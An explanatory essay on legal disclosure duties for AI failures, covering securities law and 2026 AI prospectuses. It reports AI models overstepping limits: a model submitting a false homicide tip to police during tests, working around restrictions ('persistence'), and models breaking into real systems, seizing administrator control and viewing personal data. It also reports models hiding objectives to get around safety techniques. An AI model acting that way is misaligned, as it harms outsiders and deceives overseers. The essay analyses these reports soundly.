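On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, and no detective received it.

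Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes the police's complaint that nobody had informed them for months. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

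None of the reporting laws would have required Anthropic to tell them sooner:

- **California:** The tip injured nobody and came nowhere near the threshold for catastrophic harm. The model misled the police, whereas the law covers deception of the developer. Haiku is also a small model, and if its training used less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would only have encouraged a report.
- **New York and Illinois:** Neither law was in force. New York's has the same definition as California's, so the tip would not be reportable there in 2027 either.
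- **European Union:** The event took place in the United States and caused none of the listed harms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company contacted the police, says that the incidents it covers had "minimal real-world impact". That is reasonable for a tip that ended up in a spam folder, but Anthropic could not have known that the filter would catch it, and a detective who received it could have spent days on it.

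The case has features of both a bug and a lasting limit. Anthropic could prevent a repeat of this event by keeping its tests off live websites, and it has suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. But it traced most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", Claude's tendency to work around restrictions when it cannot complete a task as given. According to Fortune, Anthropic plans to change Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", which promises less misbehavior but not an end to it.

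The police needed notice as an affected outsider. They were neither Anthropic's customers nor its regulator, so a duty to disclose limitations would not have helped them. Every American state already requires companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, usually whether or not anyone has misused it yet. A similar rule for AI agents could require a developer to notify any organisation when the developer's model has used its systems without permission or submitted false information to it. The rule would need time limits for both finding and reporting such events, because otherwise developers could report less by checking their logs less often.

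## What companies tell investors about AI failures

An AI failure can also cost a company's shareholders money if customers leave or sue and the share price falls. American securities law does not require a company to disclose every failure. It mainly forbids misleading statements, so a company takes a legal risk when it tells investors that a failure is temporary or only a possibility.

### What makes a statement misleading

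The main provision is Rule 10b-5, issued in 1942 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as half-truths, which are true but mislead because of what they leave out. In a 2024 case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the rule's ban on misleading statements. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. Under this rule, a chatbot company can keep quiet about its error rate, but if it boasts of its accuracy, it may have to mention the errors too.

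A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and its size. For example, a 5% chance of losing a $1 billion contract is likely to matter more than the certain loss of a $1 million one.

Investors who sue under the rule must also show that the company meant to deceive them, though the federal appeals courts also accept recklessness. Either is harder to prove than the negligence that Walters failed to establish against OpenAI.

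Courts treat opinions differently from statements of fact. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. In a 2015 case about that claim, the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not misleading merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can be misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it, or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. For example, a company that says it believes its chatbot is safe for medical use implies that someone has tested it for that use. The Omnicare case concerned documents for selling new shares, but several appeals courts apply the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

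In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that can protect companies from liability to investors over forecasts. A company is protected if it identified the statement as a forecast and added meaningful cautions about what might prevent it from coming true. It is also protected if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

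Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Companies going public also face a stricter law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can recover losses caused by a material misstatement in the offering documents without showing that the company was careless.

### Three sentences about one chatbot

Suppose a company with listed shares sells a chatbot that recommends doses, and its own tests show that 2% of the doses are wrong.

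A company that tells investors it will fix an AI failure next year is making a forecast, and missing the deadline is not fraud. In 2017, Tesla told investors that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it fell far short. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the safe harbour for forward-looking statements covered the claim, including the words "on track", because those words added only that Tesla thought the goal was achievable.

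The chatbot company would face greater legal risk if its engineers had already reported that they had no method that worked. Many courts hold that a meaningful warning protects even a forecast the speaker did not believe, but a warning that leaves out the main known obstacle is hardly meaningful. It would probably be enough to say "We may not find a technical solution, and our attempts so far have failed", but a general warning such as "Our plans may change" would not be enough.

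"Our product is reliable" is a statement about the present, so the safe harbour doesn't apply. The company's best defence is that the sentence is what courts call puffery, praise too vague for anyone to rely on. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed some of investors' claims against the online lender Upstart on this ground, but let them sue over more specific statements, including that its AI model adapted quickly to changes in the economy. If the chatbot company said that 99.9% of its doses were right, its own tests would contradict the statement. What counts as reliable also depends on the use. A tool for brainstorming slogans could be reliable with 2% of its answers wrong, but few people would call a dose calculator with that error rate reliable.

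The remaining sentence, "our product may produce errors", can be a half-truth if the harm has already happened, even though it looks the safest. It is a typical risk factor, a passage in a securities filing that describes what could harm the company.

### Risks that have already come true

In March 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers see private profile data since 2015. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that privacy problems could damage its business, and its next two quarterly reports said that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October.

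In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that investors could sue. It reasoned that a warning about what could happen may mislead people if it implies that nothing has happened yet. Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the bug, but the court was not persuaded, because Google depends on its users' trust and the repair did not undo three years of exposure. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Under this precedent, it may not be safe for a company that classes a failure as a fixable bug to describe that failure as hypothetical, even after a complete repair.

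The same court extended the rule in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned investors in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse people's data, although it had learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The majority held that the warning could still mislead because it presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but, after hearing argument, dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it.

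In a 2015 case about Yum Brands, the owner of KFC, another appeals court took a different view. It reasoned that risk factors concern the future, so investors are unlikely to read them as statements about the present.

Hardly anyone who reads that a chatbot "may give wrong answers" would conclude that it had never given one. Like "this road may be icy", the phrase describes something that occurs from time to time. A data leak, by contrast, had either happened by a certain date or not, so a warning that one could happen suggested that none had. Taken literally, the Ninth Circuit's approach would still condemn any developer that tells investors its model "may" hallucinate, since every developer knows that its model does.

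A company is in much the same position as Facebook, however, if it warns that errors "could cause customers to leave" when its largest customer left last month because of them. It could avoid the problem by writing "our models sometimes give wrong answers, and we have lost customers as a result". A company that considers hallucination an inherent limit has little reason to say that errors "may" occur, because it believes they will and is unsure only how many there will be.

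### What investors already know

A developer can reply with the truth-on-the-market defence, which holds that nobody was misled because the share price should already reflect what everyone knows. Newspapers have covered hallucination since 2022, and chatbot makers warn of it on the screen.

The defense that investors already knew the truth works well for the general fact that models hallucinate, but less well for facts about one company. Investors may know that all chatbots make mistakes without knowing that this company's error rate doubled after an update, or that an insurer has refused to cover it. Courts also expect the public information to have been about as prominent as the misleading statement, so an obscure technical paper might not be enough.

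Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% of organisations named reliability and managing hallucination as their main difficulty in adopting generative AI, based on the firm's survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026. An investor could argue that a problem this important to customers must be material, while the company could answer that a problem familiar to most of its customers can't have surprised the people who bought its shares.

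### Boeing's safest airplane

Companies outside the chatbot business have already disputed with investors whether a failure was temporary or built in. The costliest dispute began on October 29, 2018, when a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

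Within weeks, an internal Boeing review concluded that MCAS was an ongoing safety issue, and engineers began to redesign it. On November 27, Boeing issued a press release that pointed to possible mistakes by pilots and maintenance crews. The company left out the internal finding and assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The following month, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told investors and reporters that there had been no gaps in the plane's certification process, although he already knew of evidence to the contrary.

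In September 2022 the SEC found both sets of statements misleading. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, and the money went into a fund for investors. The SEC accused them only of negligence, under a provision that private investors cannot use. A class action that shareholders filed in Chicago in 2019 was still in progress in 2025.

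MCAS was fixable. The new version compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once. The press release was misleading because it implied that Boeing had found nothing to fix, when it had. Boeing was also far too optimistic about the schedule. Just after the second crash, it said that an update would reach the fleet within weeks, but American regulators kept the plane on the ground for 20 months. A fixable failure can therefore cost investors nearly as much as a permanent one.

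### Tesla's older computers

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it made would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. Customers could pay in advance for the software, and Elon Musk then repeatedly predicted that it was about a year away. In April 2019, for example, he forecast more than a million robotaxis by the following year. Tesla first carried paying passengers without anyone in the driver's seat in June 2025, in a few cars in Austin with an employee on board.

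The announcement about hardware implied that any shortfall was temporary, because owners would only have to wait for better software. In 2019 Tesla began replacing the original computers with a new model, Hardware 3. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would also have to replace Hardware 3 for customers who had bought the self-driving package, so in those cars, at least, the hardware was a limit that better software would not fix.

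Shareholders sued in 2023, alleging that Tesla and Elon Musk had exaggerated how safe and capable Tesla's driver-assistance technology was. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, finding that some of the statements were forecasts and that the shareholders had not adequately shown that the others were false or that Tesla knew they were.

Car buyers have had more success in court, partly because they do not have to prove an intent to defraud investors. In August 2025, another federal judge in California let a group of them sue together over whether the hardware was sufficient.

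Tesla stated its 2016 claim about hardware as a present fact, but it was in substance a forecast, because nobody knew then what hardware a self-driving car would need. Had Tesla written "we believe this hardware will be enough", investors could have asked what the belief was based on. By stating it flatly, Tesla gave them no hint that there was anything to ask. A developer that says its present architecture can eliminate hallucination is also making a prediction, until someone has done it.

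### Apple's first Siri architecture

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would draw on a user's emails and messages and act within apps. Apple advertised these features when it launched the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025, it said they would take longer than expected and postponed them to "the coming year".

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave interviewers a fuller explanation that June. He said Apple had built a first version, which he insisted was real working software, but its architecture could not reach the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to a second one. By his account, the errors were an inherent limit of the first design, and more debugging would not have removed them.

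A shareholder, Eric Tucker, sued later that month, alleging that Apple had no functional prototype when it announced the features. No court had ruled on that allegation by January 2026, when Apple and Google announced that future versions of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models.

Federighi's explanation supports Apple's claim that it was working in good faith on something real, but it could also help investors, because it raises the question of when Apple's engineers concluded that the first architecture wasn't good enough. If they concluded this in early 2025, the announcement was an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong, but if they did so before the advertisements, Apple was selling a feature based on a design it no longer trusted. Internal emails and test results would normally show the date, but investors in such cases usually can't demand them until a judge has found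 the complaint strong enough to proceed.

### People behind the software

The SEC has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI, mostly against companies that barely used it. Presto Automation did sell a working AI system, which took orders at drive-through restaurants, but it told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025 the SEC found that people had needed to intervene in the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto was in financial difficulty.

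In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors made a similar accusation against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did nearly all of them by hand. Nate's shares were not listed on any exchange, so these rules can also apply to private AI companies.

Having people correct a system's errors is a sensible precaution, and regulators often demand it, but investors still need to know about it because it adds wages that grow with sales. If workers paid 50 cents an order handle 70% of orders, a million orders cost $350,000 in wages, whereas software working alone could handle each additional order for almost nothing.

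Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but reached a settlement under consumer law in September 2024, agreeing to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure. To support a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries in a row without finding a severe error.

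### Forecasts of the end of hallucination

Technology executives have made both kinds of prediction about hallucination in public. Some expected it to be nearly solved by a certain date, and others called it permanent:

| Date | Speaker | Prediction or description |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Much less of a problem in "a year and a half, two years" |
| June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, then at Inflection AI | Largely eliminated by 2025 |
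| March 2024 | Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | Solvable, if models look up every answer |
| May 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | In some ways "an inherent feature" of the models |
| June 2024 | Tim Cook, Apple | Could never promise that Apple's AI was 100% free of it |
| May 2025 | Amr Awadallah, Vectara | Will never go away |

Altman's deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's large reduction in factual errors came with GPT-5 in August 2025, so he was roughly right about the direction, but his date was a little early. He was wrong to predict that people would no longer be talking about hallucination. In November 2024, OpenAI's expert in the *Walters* case still called it nearly impossible to prevent every such error.

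Suleyman's prediction was less accurate. At the end of 2025, most models on Artificial Analysis' test still gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Huang's remedy has helped, but chatbots with web access still gave voters wrong registration deadlines in 2026.

The executives who called hallucination inherent have not been proved wrong, but their statements were much harder to disprove than a prediction with a deadline, because any remaining error is consistent with "never". An investor who took "inherent" to mean that error rates would stay at their 2024 levels would have been badly wrong.

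None of these forecasts would be a promising basis for a lawsuit. The safe harbour would not protect OpenAI or Inflection, because it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, but investors would still have to prove that Altman or Suleyman did not believe what they said or had no reasonable basis for it. The law still gives executives some reason to call errors "inherent", because doing so avoids the record of failure that a missed deadline would create. Their sales staff have the opposite incentive, so a company may tell investors that errors are unavoidable while telling customers that they are nearly gone. If the two statements differ enough, either could be used as evidence against the other.

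### Risk factors in annual reports

American companies have rapidly added AI to the risks they list in their annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. They most often mentioned damage to their reputation, followed by cybersecurity.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Smaller companies mention AI less often than larger ones. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies paid growing attention to technical limitations, but many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

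Microsoft warned investors in its 2018 annual report that "AI algorithms may be flawed". That was and is true of every AI company, so it could not help investors decide between them. SEC rules discourage risk factors that could apply to any company, but lawyers have good reasons to keep using them. A general warning covers failures that nobody has foreseen, whereas one that gives an error rate may need correcting whenever the rate changes, and plaintiffs can check it.

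An investor would learn more from a company's answers to ordinary business questions, such as how much revenue comes from uses in which a wrong answer can injure someone, what the company spent last year on refunds and human checking, and whether its insurance covers AI errors. The answers would be useful whether or not hallucination is ever solved.

### The prospectuses of 2026

Google's parent company and Meta have published risk factors for years because their shares are listed. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were private companies, so they did not have to. That began to change in May 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed a prospectus. Anthropic filed one in October. OpenAI has put off its offering, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026).

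Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statutory safe harbour for forecasts, so it does not protect those in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Courts also have an older doctrine, which does cover IPOs, that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. This helps to explain why SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), also for an IPO, has a section of cautions about forward-looking statements.

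The potential damages are large enough to make lawyers careful. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026) reported on November 18 that Anthropic and its founders were marketing 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If investors bought them all at $78 and the price later fell to $60, a successful claim under section 11 could cost up to $18 a share, or almost $15 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving the fall had other causes.

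Anthropic's risk factors are unusually long. They fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

Much of the text is conditional. In the passage Ortutay quotes, Anthropic says its business would suffer if people misused its models, "or if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". By then Anthropic had already withdrawn Fable 5 for more than two weeks after researchers found a way around its safeguards. Read alone, the "if" presents safeguard failure as hypothetical when it had already happened, which is also the problem with Facebook's "could".

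Courts read the document as a whole, however, and Anthropic is more direct elsewhere. It writes that attackers "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI's help (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also describes its own failures, including security tests in which its models broke into real computer systems. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). In one case, a model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. An investor who reads that can hardly think the risk of a model escaping its test environment is hypothetical.

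On liability for ordinary errors, Anthropic warns that its models' output or its agents' actions could lead to claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn. An invented dose would fit that description. The company also says courts have not settled whether AI is a product or a service, Almazora reports. This is a fair account of the law after the Character.AI case, but investors cannot learn from it how often the company's models make such errors.

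Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result", as Nolan quotes. It warns that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. In an amended version filed on November 2, it told investors that it "may imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up research, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These passages are more useful than the standard warning that AI may be flawed, because each describes a specific change investors can watch for.

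Critics disagree about whether the warnings are too dramatic or too mild. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest a company has ever made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions the risk to human survival only briefly, and treats most alignment problems as routine. The criticism about emphasis is fair, since a few sentences about extinction are easy to miss among 69,800 words. But investors can't easily factor extinction into what they pay for a share, because no price would compensate for it. The accounts of passwords and test environments are more useful to them because they show the kind of failure that could lead to a lawsuit or another forced withdrawal.

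SpaceX's prospectus raises the opposite problem, because some of the failures it warns of come from features the company chose to offer. SpaceX tells investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks, including misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Grok had produced millions of sexualised edits of real people's photographs a few months earlier, so "potential" would be misleading if the prospectus did not disclose this elsewhere. The passage also links the risk of such images to a mode that SpaceX could switch off, which makes them hard to class as an inherent limit of the technology.
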